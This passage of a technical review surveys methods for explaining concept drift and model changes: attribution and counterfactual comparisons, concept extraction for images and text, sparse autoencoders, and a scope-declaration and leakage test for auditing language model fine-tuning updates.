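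| Model type | Average total change in attributions | Conservation error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.2 | 29.6 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.4 | 18.0 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.3 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The method's attributions stayed the same, as they should, when the two versions differed only in a technical setting, such as how a program searches for nearest neighbours. For random forests, the size of the attribution changes was a good indicator of which cases had changed. But the conservation error made up most of the total, so the scores for individual features don't add up to the change they are meant to explain.

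For gradient boosting, which builds trees that correct one another's errors, the attribution changes revealed little about which outputs had changed. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky if the attributions change substantially and the coupling is below 0.2. This rule would flag many gradient boosting updates as risky, but the problem could be occlusion rather than the update. The models in each pair had different settings but the same training data, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on a model retrained after drift.

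Muschalik and colleagues studied models that adapt to drift. They measure each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the cases and recording how much the model's error rises. To avoid overwhelming the user, their program reports a change in importance only if the error-rate detector ADWIN has raised an alarm and the expected discrepancy exceeds a threshold.

In one test, the models classified objects by shape, size and colour. At first only small red objects were positive, and later all medium and large objects were. For a nearest-neighbour model, the importance of size rose from 0.15 to 0.44 and that of colour fell from 0.15 to zero. The measured discrepancy of 0.78 matched the share of possible objects that had changed class (21 of 27). But these numbers leave out that small red objects went from positive to negative, because importance doesn't measure where in the input space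 the classes changed or in which direction.

Correlated features caused further problems in a test with synthetic loans, in which the approval rule changed from using age and salary to using age and education. The program correctly reported that education had replaced salary. It also reported that commission had lost importance, although neither rule used it, because commission depended on salary and the old model had relied on both. Age appeared to gain importance even though its part in the rule hadn't changed. Muschalik and colleagues advise caution with such results unless the model is accurate.

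### Counterfactuals under both models

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a case that would reverse the model's decision. Artelt and colleagues choose cases that both models classify correctly, find the closest counterfactual under each model, and compare the two feature by feature. This can reveal a boundary that has moved close to a case without crossing it. For example, both of the lender's models approve employed homeowners. No change of job or housing would lead to a refusal under the old model, but moving into a rented flat would do so under the new one.

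For linear models, the shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so the angle between the two counterfactual changes equals the angle between the two boundaries. This is approximately true for other models with smooth boundaries, because these are almost straight at close range.

Artelt and colleagues use this angle to find the cases most worth showing to a person. Computing exact counterfactuals for every case can be slow, so they use the slope of the model's score to approximate each counterfactual's direction. In smartphone recordings of people walking on level ground and on stairs, the 500 most affected cases showed the same changes as the full test set, which was three times as large, but with less noise.

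Their most practical example uses 1,000 German loan applications. They trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or younger, then retrained it on all ages. Under the retrained tree, some refused applicants could have got a loan by asking for more money. A list of changed decisions can miss this problem because an applicant refused by both models is outside the disagreement region.

To correct the problem, they retrained the model with extra labeled cases that fix the decisions it should preserve. In general form, the new model minimizes:

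distance from the old model + C × errors on new data + C′ × errors on the extra cases

The constants C and C′ set how much each kind of error matters. With these constraints, asking for a larger loan almost never turned a refusal into an approval.

Counterfactuals also have drawbacks. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* notes that they take a lot of computation, that a case can have several, and that they resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a model. If two counterfactuals are equally close, a program may return one for the old model and the other for the new, which looks like a change even if the boundary has not moved.

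### Tracking groups of counterfactuals

A thousand separate counterfactuals are too many to read. Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, summarize them with an existing algorithm called GLANCE. It computes a counterfactual for every case and then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The distance between groups i and j is:

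‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + 1 − cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the centre of a group and cᵢ is the average change that reverses the decision for its members. Groups merge if their members are alike and need similar changes. After a drift, the analyst repeats the procedure with the new data and model, matches each old group to the nearest new one, and checks whether xᵢ or cᵢ differs.

Stępka and Stefanowski tried this on three artificial drifts:

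| Simulated drift | Average disagreement | Change in the groups |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of cases vanishes | About 0 | Its group disappears, and the changes needed by other groups shift moderately |
| Two clusters swap classes | About 0.5 | The groups swap classes, and the changes they need reverse direction |
| Clusters move and the boundary moves | 0.1 | One group moves and needs a different change, and another disappears |

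In the first experiment, the two models made nearly the same predictions, but the counterfactuals changed. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the model's underlying logic had shifted in a way that disagreement couldn't reveal. This is possible, since a boundary can move through an empty part of the input space without affecting any existing case. But their method looks for counterfactuals where data are plentiful, so when a cluster vanishes, any counterfactual that pointed to it must point elsewhere, even if the model hasn't changed. An analyst who suspects a shift in an empty region can check more directly by running both models on artificial inputs placed there.

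The method also assumes that the data form distinct clusters, and it has been tried only on data that do. The results can also depend on the counterfactual algorithm. GLANCE's original one gave very different groups for different random seeds, so Stępka and Stefanowski replaced it.

### Descriptions written by a language model

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses a language model to describe the differences between two classifiers. The language model receives a sample of cases with both classifiers' decisions and describes where they differ and which features matter. The description's score depends on how well a second language model can use it to predict one classifier's decisions on new cases, given the other classifier's decisions.

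The classifiers in each pair were about equally accurate but made different decisions on 15–30% of cases. In one experiment, pairs of decision trees predicted whether people would donate blood again, and disagreed on 20–25% of cases. Using accounts by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second language model was right on 83% of the cases where the trees agreed and 70% of those where they disagreed. That is about 80% overall, only slightly better than assuming the trees always agree. At these rates, 51–58% of the disagreements it predicted were real.

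The accounts improved when the language model was also given the trees' splits. The second model then correctly identified 94% of agreements and 75% of disagreements, so 76–81% of the disagreements it predicted were real. Providing the classifiers' internals helped much less for logistic regression and small neural networks. These experiments used language models from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

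In another test that was closer to drift, Doda and colleagues trained the second classifier on data in which they had reversed the sign of a quarter of one feature's values. Given accounts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second language model was right on 88% of the disagreements between logistic regression models.

A sample can easily leave out a rare disagreement. The blood donation accounts were based on about 157 cases each, so if two models differed on 1% of cases, each sample would contain about one or two disagreements. A language model might then overlook the difference or invent a general rule from a single case. Its account can sound equally convincing either way, so the analyst should test any stated rule by running both classifiers on new cases that fit it.

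### Does a changed explanation mean a changed model?

Methods that compare explanations assume that a difference between them comes from the model. Ozechi tested explanations on the fraud data with a fixed model, an isolation forest, which flags transactions that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Ozechi trained it once, applied it to four later windows, and used an explanation method to rank the features behind each score.

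The rankings in adjacent windows were similar but not identical, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83. Replacing the five highest-ranked features with typical values changed the model's score by 3.5% in the first later window and by 3.2% in the fourth, so the explanations became 9.1% less faithful by this measure. Because the model stayed the same, new inputs alone caused the changes in both the rankings and their faithfulness.

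A fair comparison therefore has to explain both models on the same cases, as Hemmat and Fatemi do. Muschalik and colleagues calculate each model's importance scores on its own window, and Stępka and Stefanowski use different data to compute their groups before and after the drift. Some of the changes these two studies report may come from the data rather than the model.

Ozechi also checked whether old explanations still apply after retraining. The features they ranked highest had 72–77% as much effect on the retrained models as the top features from fresh explanations, and about 14 to 16 times as much as random features. The gap between old and fresh explanations was already present in the first later window and didn't grow. Drift may not be the only cause, since two isolation forests trained on the same data also differ by chance. The study covers only one dataset, one kind of model and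 one explanation method.

*ReasonX* (2026) shows that explanations can differ without any drift. It split an income dataset in half, trained a decision tree on each half with the same settings, and compared the trees' rules for the same person. The rules had slightly different limits for capital gains. An analyst can estimate how much change to expect by chance by training pairs of models on random halves of one window and comparing their explanations. A difference between the old and new models is worth taking seriously only if it is clearly larger than the differences within these pairs.

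Explanations can also stay the same while the data change. *CredWise* (2026) used SHAP, a method that bases attributions on Shapley values, to rank the features of a credit model in 2017 and 2018, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. Yet the Population Stability Index for the share of available credit that borrowers were using reached 0.33 in 2018, above the usual limit for action. In *FMMO* (2026), changes in the inputs left SHAP's top features almost unchanged in one experiment, but in another only a third of the top three stayed in place. A stable ranking is evidence about how the model uses its features, and gives little indication of whether the inputs have drifted.

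Researchers still lack good ways to judge explanations of change. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) notes that existing measures assess an explanation at a single point in time, and that even very similar counterfactual methods can give very different answers. Few datasets come with known correct explanations, and few studies test whether explanations help the people who use them. Rules that describe where two models disagree are easier to check than most other descriptions, because anyone who can run both of the lender's models can count how many employed renters, and how many other applicants, get a different decision.

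## Can a change in images or text be described in human concepts?

The lender's columns have names, so people can understand "housing changed". A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and nobody can tell what changed in the scene from a rise in number 31,407. The coordinates of an embedding don't even correspond to places in the picture. To explain drift in images or text, a method has to describe it in terms people recognize, such as a new building or a ruder tone.

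*One or two things we know about concept drift* calls drift explanation an inherently ill-defined problem. One drifting feature is enough to detect drift, but an explanation may have to cover how all the drifting features interact. The right form of explanation also depends on the application. Researchers have tried explaining drift with marked pixels, pairs of pictures, lists of concepts and sentences.

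### Explaining a model of the drift

Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, proposed describing drift through typical examples and their counterfactuals. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* turned this into a general recipe:

1. Train a domain classifier on the two windows.
2. Use it to locate the drifting cases.
3. Cluster the drifting cases from each window and take a typical case from each cluster.
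4. Explain the classifier's predictions for these typical cases, using any method for explaining models.

Drift is a dependence between data and time. The classifier learns this dependence, so explaining the classifier can also explain the drift. But if the classifier has learned the drift badly, the explanation will describe the classifier's mistakes.

The choice of method in step 4 matters a great deal. Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, use the example of a stationary webcam whose view gains or loses a building. Three common kinds of explanation would give the webcam's owner quite different things:

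| Explanation | What the owner gets | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Feature relevance | One score per pixel for the whole stream | What the high-scoring pixels show |
| Saliency | One picture with the influential pixels marked | Whether a building appeared, vanished or changed colour |
| Contrasting pair | The same view with and without the building | Which difference matters, if the pictures differ in several ways |

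Feature relevance works poorly on pixels because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so shuffling one pixel's values hardly affects the predictions. It also assumes that a pixel always shows the same thing, which is roughly true of a fixed webcam but not of photographs of animals.

A saliency map shows which pixels of one picture would change the prediction most if altered slightly. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* gives the example of a highlighted fox, which could mean either that the foxes' fur changed colour or that there are no more foxes.

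A contrasting pair consists of a typical case and its counterfactual, a similar case that the model assigns to the other window. In one test by Hinder and colleagues, the handwritten digits 1, 3 and 4 appeared before the drift and 7, 8 and 4 after it. The pairs contained only 1, 3, 7 and 8, correctly omitting the 4. The method also worked despite mistakes in step 2. On weather records with one shifted feature, it identified that feature with an F1 score of 0.90, and the score did not change when the researchers marked 40% of the samples as unaffected.

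Changes in photographs are harder to describe, because small changes to pixels can alter a model's output without changing what a person sees. The counterfactual can be chosen from real pictures to avoid this, but the nearest one from the other window may also differ in weather or traffic. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* instead generated new pictures for a stream in which grey foxes replaced red ones. The fur changed colour while the posture stayed nearly the same. However, the image generator had already learned classes of animal, and according to the paper, the method probably wouldn't work as well on drift that doesn't match what the generator was built for. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) similarly translates images from one distribution into the other.

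The viewer still has to work out what the pairs have in common. With forty pairs, that means looking through them all to conclude that the species of fox changed.

### Concepts as directions

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to examine how a neural network represents a concept it was never trained to name. Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. To define "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then passes both sets through the network. A linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

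The analyst can then test whether the network's output depends on the concept. If h is the network's score for "zebra" and v is the concept vector, the sensitivity for one picture is:

S = ∇h · v

A picture's sensitivity to stripes is the rate at which its zebra score rises as its activations move in the striped direction. In a layer with two numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the score. The share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity summarizes the result for the whole class.

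Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its results differ consistently from 50%. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that a network relied on arms to recognize dumbbells.

To study drift, the analyst can replace "zebra" with "later window" and test whether more of a concept makes a picture look more recent. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) used a related method that ranks a set of human concepts by how strongly a shift affects them. They tested it on two collections of artificial shapes, where the possible concepts are known in advance. Both methods can report only the concepts they are given, so the webcam's owner would have to think of "building" first.

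Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, extract the concepts from the stream itself. An existing network first turns every image into a list of non-negative numbers, and a random forest learns to predict the window from these lists. The algorithm then cuts the images into patches and factorizes the patches' activations, separately for each window:

A ≈ U × Vᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations of one patch, each column of V is a concept, and U records how much of each concept a patch contains. No entry may be negative, so concepts can only be added together, which encourages them to correspond to parts of a picture, such as a head or an area of fur. To measure a concept's importance for an image, the algorithm masks concepts in many combinations and records how much the forest's prediction varies.

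This gives explanations at three levels. The local explanation shows which concepts mattered in one image and where they are. The phase explanation averages the importance scores over all images that the forest assigns to one window. The global explanation shows, for each window, the share of images in which each concept was the most important. If a concept is the most important in 20% of earlier images and in no later ones, whatever it depicts has probably disappeared.

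Roberts and colleagues tested the global explanation on two streams of 500 images, one of food and one of wolves and foxes. They randomly assigned each class to the earlier window, the later window or both, and repeated this 50 times. To see how much information a single concept retains, they built a simple rule that assigns each image to the window where its most important concept more often ranks first.

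| | Food | Wolves and foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the random forest | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy of the one-concept rule | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Cases where the two agree | 82.9% | 84.8% |

These accuracies are better than they look. If a third of the images belong to classes that occur in both windows, even a perfect classifier has to guess on those and would get only about 83% right. The rule can't replace the forest, however, because it needs the forest to determine which concept is most important.

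In one stream, the images changed from red wolves and Arctic foxes to white wolves and grey foxes. Among the most frequent concepts, those found only in the earlier window matched a red wolf's body and an Arctic fox's head and fur, while those found only in the later window matched white wolves and a grey fox. Two concepts appeared in both windows and showed the faces of a timber wolf and a red fox, neither of which had drifted. But the algorithm outputs only numbered concepts with sample patches, and the researchers who named them already knew which animals had changed.

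### Sentences that separate two sets of texts

A language model can also supply the names. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses a proposer and a verifier to describe how two sets of texts differ. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how the second group differs. A domain classifier helps choose texts typical of their set. The proposer makes 60 proposals from different samples. The verifier then takes 400 random pairs, with one text from each set, and judges which text fits each proposal better. The method reports the five proposals that separate the sets best.

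The method was tested on 54 pairs of text sets that people had already described. Without special training or a verifier, a smaller GPT-3 model came close to a human description in 7% of cases. Training and verification raised this to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%. The method also revealed that a dataset widely used to test for subjective language really contrasts film reviews with plot summaries. In a spam-detection dataset, it found more links in the spam than in the other messages. A spam filter trained on that dataset classified ten of the researchers' own messages as spam when they contained links, and none of them once the links were removed.

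A sentence can fit the texts that inspired it and fail on others. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore used half of each set to find differences and kept the other half for checking them. They also told the proposer what the user wanted to know. The validity of a sentence h is the difference in how often it is true of the two sets:

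V(h) = (share of texts in A for which h is true) − (share of texts in B for which h is true)

On real data the system produced 3,296 findings. Checking them by hand was expensive, so the researchers selected 21 promising ones. Crowdworkers' judgments on the held-out texts confirmed 13 of these, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline. The language model estimated the difference at 38 percentage points, but the crowdworkers found 16. The model's estimates were also too high for the other four findings the paper details, so it is worth having people check at least a sample.

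Planted differences were harder to find. The researchers generated pairs of text sets with one difference the user had asked about, such as topic, and a more obvious one the user had not asked about, such as language. The best version, which used GPT-4 as the proposer, identified the right difference in 27% of cases. Without the user's goal and the validation step, this fell to 5%. Current language models would probably do much better.

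Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applied the same idea to pictures. One model captioned the pictures and another proposed differences between the sets. On the hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, the first proposal scored 61% on average and the best of five scored 80%. With enough pictures from the webcam, such a system could produce the description "shows a new building" without anyone suggesting buildings first.

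### Counting the features of a sparse autoencoder

Proposing sentences requires a language model to read many texts again for each comparison. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead label each text once with thousands of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a language model. It converts each list of activations x into a longer list a, and then tries to rebuild x:

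a = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ is a simple function applied entry by entry. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ is close to x while nearly all entries of a are zero. Because so few entries are active at a time, each one, called a latent or feature, tends to respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of dogs. Another language model labels each feature by comparing ten passages that activate it with ten that don't.

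Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama only reads the texts, so they can come from any source. If the feature "mentions of dogs" is active in 120 of 1,000 earlier texts and 300 of 1,000 later ones, the difference is 18 percentage points. The method ranks all features by this difference, relabels the top 200, and uses a language model to condense them into at most ten hypotheses.

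The first test was whether the autoencoder's top features matched known differences in film genre and in tone. A feature scored 1 if it had the same meaning as the known difference and 0.5 if it had a related one. The average scores were 0.75 for genre and 0.80 for tone. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78 when simply asked for the main difference, so the autoencoder was not clearly better on these easy cases.

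The texts without known differences were responses from different language models. A language model judged whether each hypothesis was true of each response. A hypothesis counted as verified if how often it was true differed by more than one percentage point. Coverage was the share of prompts for which at least one hypothesis was true only of the model under study.

| | One model against nine others | Two sets of responses |
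|---|---|---|
| Share of hypotheses verified | Higher with the autoencoder | Similar |
| Coverage | Higher with the autoencoder | Similar or slightly lower |
| Tokens used by methods with language models alone | 7 to 8 times as many | About 2 times as many |

Comparing an earlier window with a later one involves only two sets, and in that case the main benefit is lower cost. The threshold for verification was also low. For a property found in half of all texts, two independent sets of 1,000 texts would differ by more than one percentage point in a given direction about a third of the time by chance. An analyst who wants to rely on a hypothesis should test it on fresh texts, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2023.

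### Concepts that nobody supplied

A method that scores a list of concepts can't report a concept that isn't on the list. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human and machine-written texts by attributes such as formal language, neutral tone and technical references. If the machine-written texts differed mainly in having fewer spelling mistakes, this comparison would not show it.

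Extracting concepts automatically makes the list longer, but the list can still miss concepts. Factorization can find only what the network represents. An autoencoder's features depend on its training data, and Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features. They suggest this may be because the company that built the autoencoder removed many harmful features. If so, an analyst looking for a rise in threats or abuse would lack some of the most useful labels.

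Methods that propose sentences come closest to answering the objection, since no one has to list the concepts beforehand, but they can still miss changes. A proposer that reads only five texts from each set will usually miss a rare change. A short sentence, like a test of a single feature, can miss a change in how features combine. For example, if business customers used to complain about prices and private customers about delays, and the two groups have since swapped complaints, "complains about prices" may be true as often as before. Zhong and colleagues suggested in 2022 that future systems could combine several statements.

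They also point out that people from different social backgrounds disagree about what counts as "offensive". A finding that later texts are more offensive therefore depends on who, or which model, judged them.

### Do people understand the explanations?

Few studies have checked this. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps for networks that could classify a picture by its content or by a caption written on it. The researchers had tested the networks on pictures without captions, so they knew which of the two each network relied on. The participants identified the one each network used 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is a strong reason to doubt saliency maps, but the experiment did not involve drift, and the participants did not see concept scores for comparison.

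The tests of contrasting pairs and of extracted concepts involved no users. The papers on contrasting pairs cite psychological research suggesting that people find contrasts natural. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that an engineer would draw the right conclusion from a particular pair. For text, crowdworkers judged whether sentences were true, and researchers judged whether they were relevant.

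Even the goal of a study of drift is hard to define. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare language model outputs, participants had no common way to say how similar two collections of text were. One asked whether stories with many different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. A drift study could avoid this difficulty by showing engineers the same fault as marked pixels, a pair of pictures or a sentence, and counting how many choose the right repair.

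## Did an updated language model change only where it was meant to?

When the lender's analyst compares two years of loans, the applicants and their behaviour may both have changed. A developer who updates a language model can avoid this problem by giving the old and new versions the same prompts. P(X) is then the same for both, so any difference beyond chance comes from the model.

A developer who updates a model usually wants some of its behaviour to change. Someone who trains an assistant on medical questions, for example, wants its medical answers to change but not its legal ones. Regulators have started to rely on the distinction between planned and unplanned changes. The EU AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider predetermined them in the first one, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in advance. Both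 rules presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a way to produce that evidence for language models.

### How much an unchanged model differs from itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even if it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different texts. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them slightly affects the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast serving software chooses this order based on how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

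*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) measured how two common speed-ups change the outputs of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Running 60 prompts a second time the same way reproduced every output. Processing prompts in batches of four instead of singly changed 69% of 150 outputs, each at most 128 tokens long. Longer outputs have more chances to diverge. With the second speed-up, which checks several guessed tokens at once, 32% of outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128.

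Self-disagreement is how often an unchanged model gives a different output when run again. It is low when the output is a single choice. In Usama and Qadir's tests, changing the batches altered 0.7% of one model's multiple-choice answers and 0.9% of another's. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports self-disagreement of at most 1.5% on classification tasks, but 9–10% on maths problems that the model works out in writing. A developer can attribute changed outputs to an update only if their rate clearly exceeds these figures.

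### Declaring the scope before training

In Usama and Qadir's method, the developer declares a scope E before the update exists. E is the region of inputs where the update will change behaviour. It can be defined by a rule, a description in words that a fixed model applies, or a score with a threshold. The developer then publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.

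After training, the developer runs both versions on the same traffic. The inputs on which they decide differently, which the section on decision boundaries called the disagreement region, are the update's footprint. Two rates describe how well the footprint fits the scope:

leakage = P(decision changed | input outside E)

containment = P(input inside E | decision changed)

One of their test updates imitates a company policy of filing science and technology news under business. The declared scope is the classification of news articles, which makes up 8.9% of the traffic. After training on 2,000 articles, Qwen2.5-7B changed 23.7% of its decisions inside the scope and 21.8% outside it. For 10,000 queries, that comes to:

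| | Queries | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope | 890 | 211 |
| Outside the scope | 9,110 | 1,986 |

Containment is therefore only about 10%, because nine out of ten changed decisions had nothing to do with classifying news.

The scope needs to be set before training, because a developer who chose it afterward could include everything that had changed and get zero leakage. A scope that covers all inputs also has zero leakage, so a leakage figure means little unless the developer reports how much of the traffic the scope covers.

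### Why a limit on total disagreement doesn't work

A simpler check would limit the share of all decisions that an update may change. *RADE* (2026) recommends tracking a share of this kind from version to version, but only to find requests that need inspection, since an update may change outcomes for the better. As a pass mark, the total has a basic flaw. It adds up the intended and unintended changes:

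total disagreement = P(E) × (change rate inside E) + (1 − P(E)) × leakage

For the policy update, the first term alone is 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1%. A 2% limit would therefore reject this update even if it had no leakage, while a 5% limit would accept an update that left the news unchanged and changed 5% of everything else.

A change in overall accuracy doesn't show how many decisions changed. Usama and Qadir also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical exam questions. Outside medicine, 9.9% of its decisions changed, but its accuracy rose by only 1.1 points because the gains and losses mostly cancelled. About 4.4% of decisions went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and the remaining 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

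### A test that needs no labels

Leakage compares two models with each other, so nobody has to know the correct answers. A simplified version of Usama and Qadir's test works as follows, for a leakage limit of 5% and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying an update:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Take a random query from the traffic, and skip it if it falls inside the declared scope.
3. Run both versions. If they make the same decision, multiply the score by 1.042. If they differ, multiply it by 0.2.
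4. Certify the update as soon as the score reaches 20. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Each factor is the probability of an observation if the leakage is 1%, divided by its probability if the leakage is 5% (0.99/0.95 for no difference and 0.01/0.05 for a difference). On average, the score stays the same if the true leakage is 5% and shrinks if it is higher. In either case, a theorem proved by Jean Ville in 1939 limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to at most one in 20. With no differences, the score reaches 20 after 73 queries, and each difference adds about 39 more. The full test uses a weighted average of ten such scores, each based on a different leakage below the limit.

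The developer can watch the score continuously and stop at any moment, which would invalidate an ordinary test. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% limit. Recomputing an ordinary confidence bound every five queries wrongly certified 33% of them, compared with 3.3% for the sequential test. Most of the certificates they report come from a slower variant of the sequential test that gives a running upper bound on leakage and doesn't need a preset limit.

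### Narrow updates had wide effects

The experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains as traffic. A model's decision was the option letter it gave the highest probability. Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of six models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training methods included reinforcement learning, retraining all the weights, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The six models are open models from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best.

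These are the results for LoRA on the two main models:

| Update | Traffic in scope | Containment, Qwen2.5-7B | Containment, Llama-3.1-8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B | Leakage, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 18.4% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Legal | 11.1% | 24.0% | 22.3% | 9.5% | 15.6% |
| Policy | 8.9% | 9.7% | 7.6% | 21.8% | 30.5% |

Including repeated runs, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions these updates changed were inside the declared scope. If an update changed decisions at random, this percentage would equal the share of traffic in scope. The medical and legal updates did better than random, but the policy update hardly differed from it.

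The policy update leaked so much partly because of a flaw in its training data. The news questions always listed business as option C and science and technology as option D. The model became biased toward the letter C, and more than four fifths of the decisions that changed outside the scope changed to C. Shuffling the options in training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, but both rates are still far above self-disagreement.

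To predict where an update would leak, Usama and Qadir ranked the out-of-scope queries by how well they fitted the declared scope, and separately by their similarity to the training examples. Neither ranking found the changed decisions much better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.42 to 0.58). The old model's closeness to choosing another answer was a much better predictor for the medical and legal updates (0.86 to 0.91). A trial run with a quarter of the training steps gave 0.85 to 0.96 in seven of eight cases. A developer could in principle use such forecasts to declare a more realistic scope, but that scope would have to cover 19–40% of the traffic to reduce leakage to 5%.

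### What leakage depends on

The Kullback-Leibler distance, which kdq-trees use to compare two windows, can also compare the probabilities that the old and new models give to the possible answers to one query. Usama and Qadir call it the KL divergence and compute it with natural logarithms. Across all 256 variants, the average divergence on out-of-scope queries had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage. The two are bound to be related, because both are calculated from the same answer probabilities. If g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its first and second choices, the decision can change only if the divergence is at least g²/2. A divergence of 0.02 may be enough when those probabilities are 60% and 40%, but it takes at least 0.405 when they are 95% and 5%. The correlation was nearly as high (0.92) when Usama and Qadir measured the divergence on separate queries, so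 a developer can use the divergence to screen updates before an audit. It is less precise for updates with leakage below 6%, where the correlation on separate queries was only 0.59.

KL divergence is also less useful for predicting which correct answers an update will make wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared signals for predicting this in new releases of open models. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the strongest signal. Measures based on KL or likelihood helped most often on harder maths and on code, and no signal was best for every update. Sheng and Lu also note that earlier studies disagree about whether KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets.

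### Anchoring an update to the old model

The obvious ways to reduce leakage from the policy update either left too much of it or removed much of the update's intended effect. Penalizing large changes to the weights kept the effect, but leakage was still 10.8% on Qwen and 20.4% on Llama. Applying only a quarter of the update's weight changes cut leakage to 4.4% on Qwen and 7.5% on Llama, but the share of science and technology articles that moved to business rose by only 36 and 45 percentage points, instead of about 83.

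Anchoring worked better. During training, the developer also shows the model unlabeled prompts from outside the scope and penalizes it for departing from the old model's answers:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL on the anchor prompts

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. These are the results with β = 1, where the effect is the gain in accuracy for the medical and legal updates and the rise in refiled articles for the policy update:

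| Update and model | Leakage without anchoring | Leakage with anchoring | Effect without anchoring | Effect with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Legal, Qwen | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
| Policy, Qwen | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 | +84.3 |
| Medical, Llama | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Legal, Llama | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Policy, Llama | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 | +83.9 |

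None of the plain LoRA updates could be certified for 5% leakage. With anchoring, and β = 10 where needed, all six updates in the table were certified after 200 to 1,750 unlabeled queries. They passed again on 11,951 queries that Usama and Qadir had held back until the end.

In a larger test with 6,277 medical questions, anchoring reduced Qwen's accuracy gain from 2.8 points with the plain update to between 1.5 and 2.2. Anchoring also suppresses useful side effects, such as the medical update's small gain in other fields. For anchoring to work, the anchor prompts have to be in the same format as the traffic they protect, so ordinary chat text barely helped with multiple-choice questions. When all the weights were retrained, only the smallest of three learning rates brought leakage low enough. Anchored versions of Mistral-7B still leaked too much to pass reliably.

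Small changes outside the intended scope also add up over a series of updates. After four plain updates, Qwen's decisions differed from the original model's on 19.0% of the queries outside all the declared scopes, and Llama's differed on 41.1%. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. The guaranteed limit on these changes is the sum of the limits for the separate updates, so 20 updates certified at 5% each have a combined limit of 100%, which is no guarantee.

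### What an average can hide

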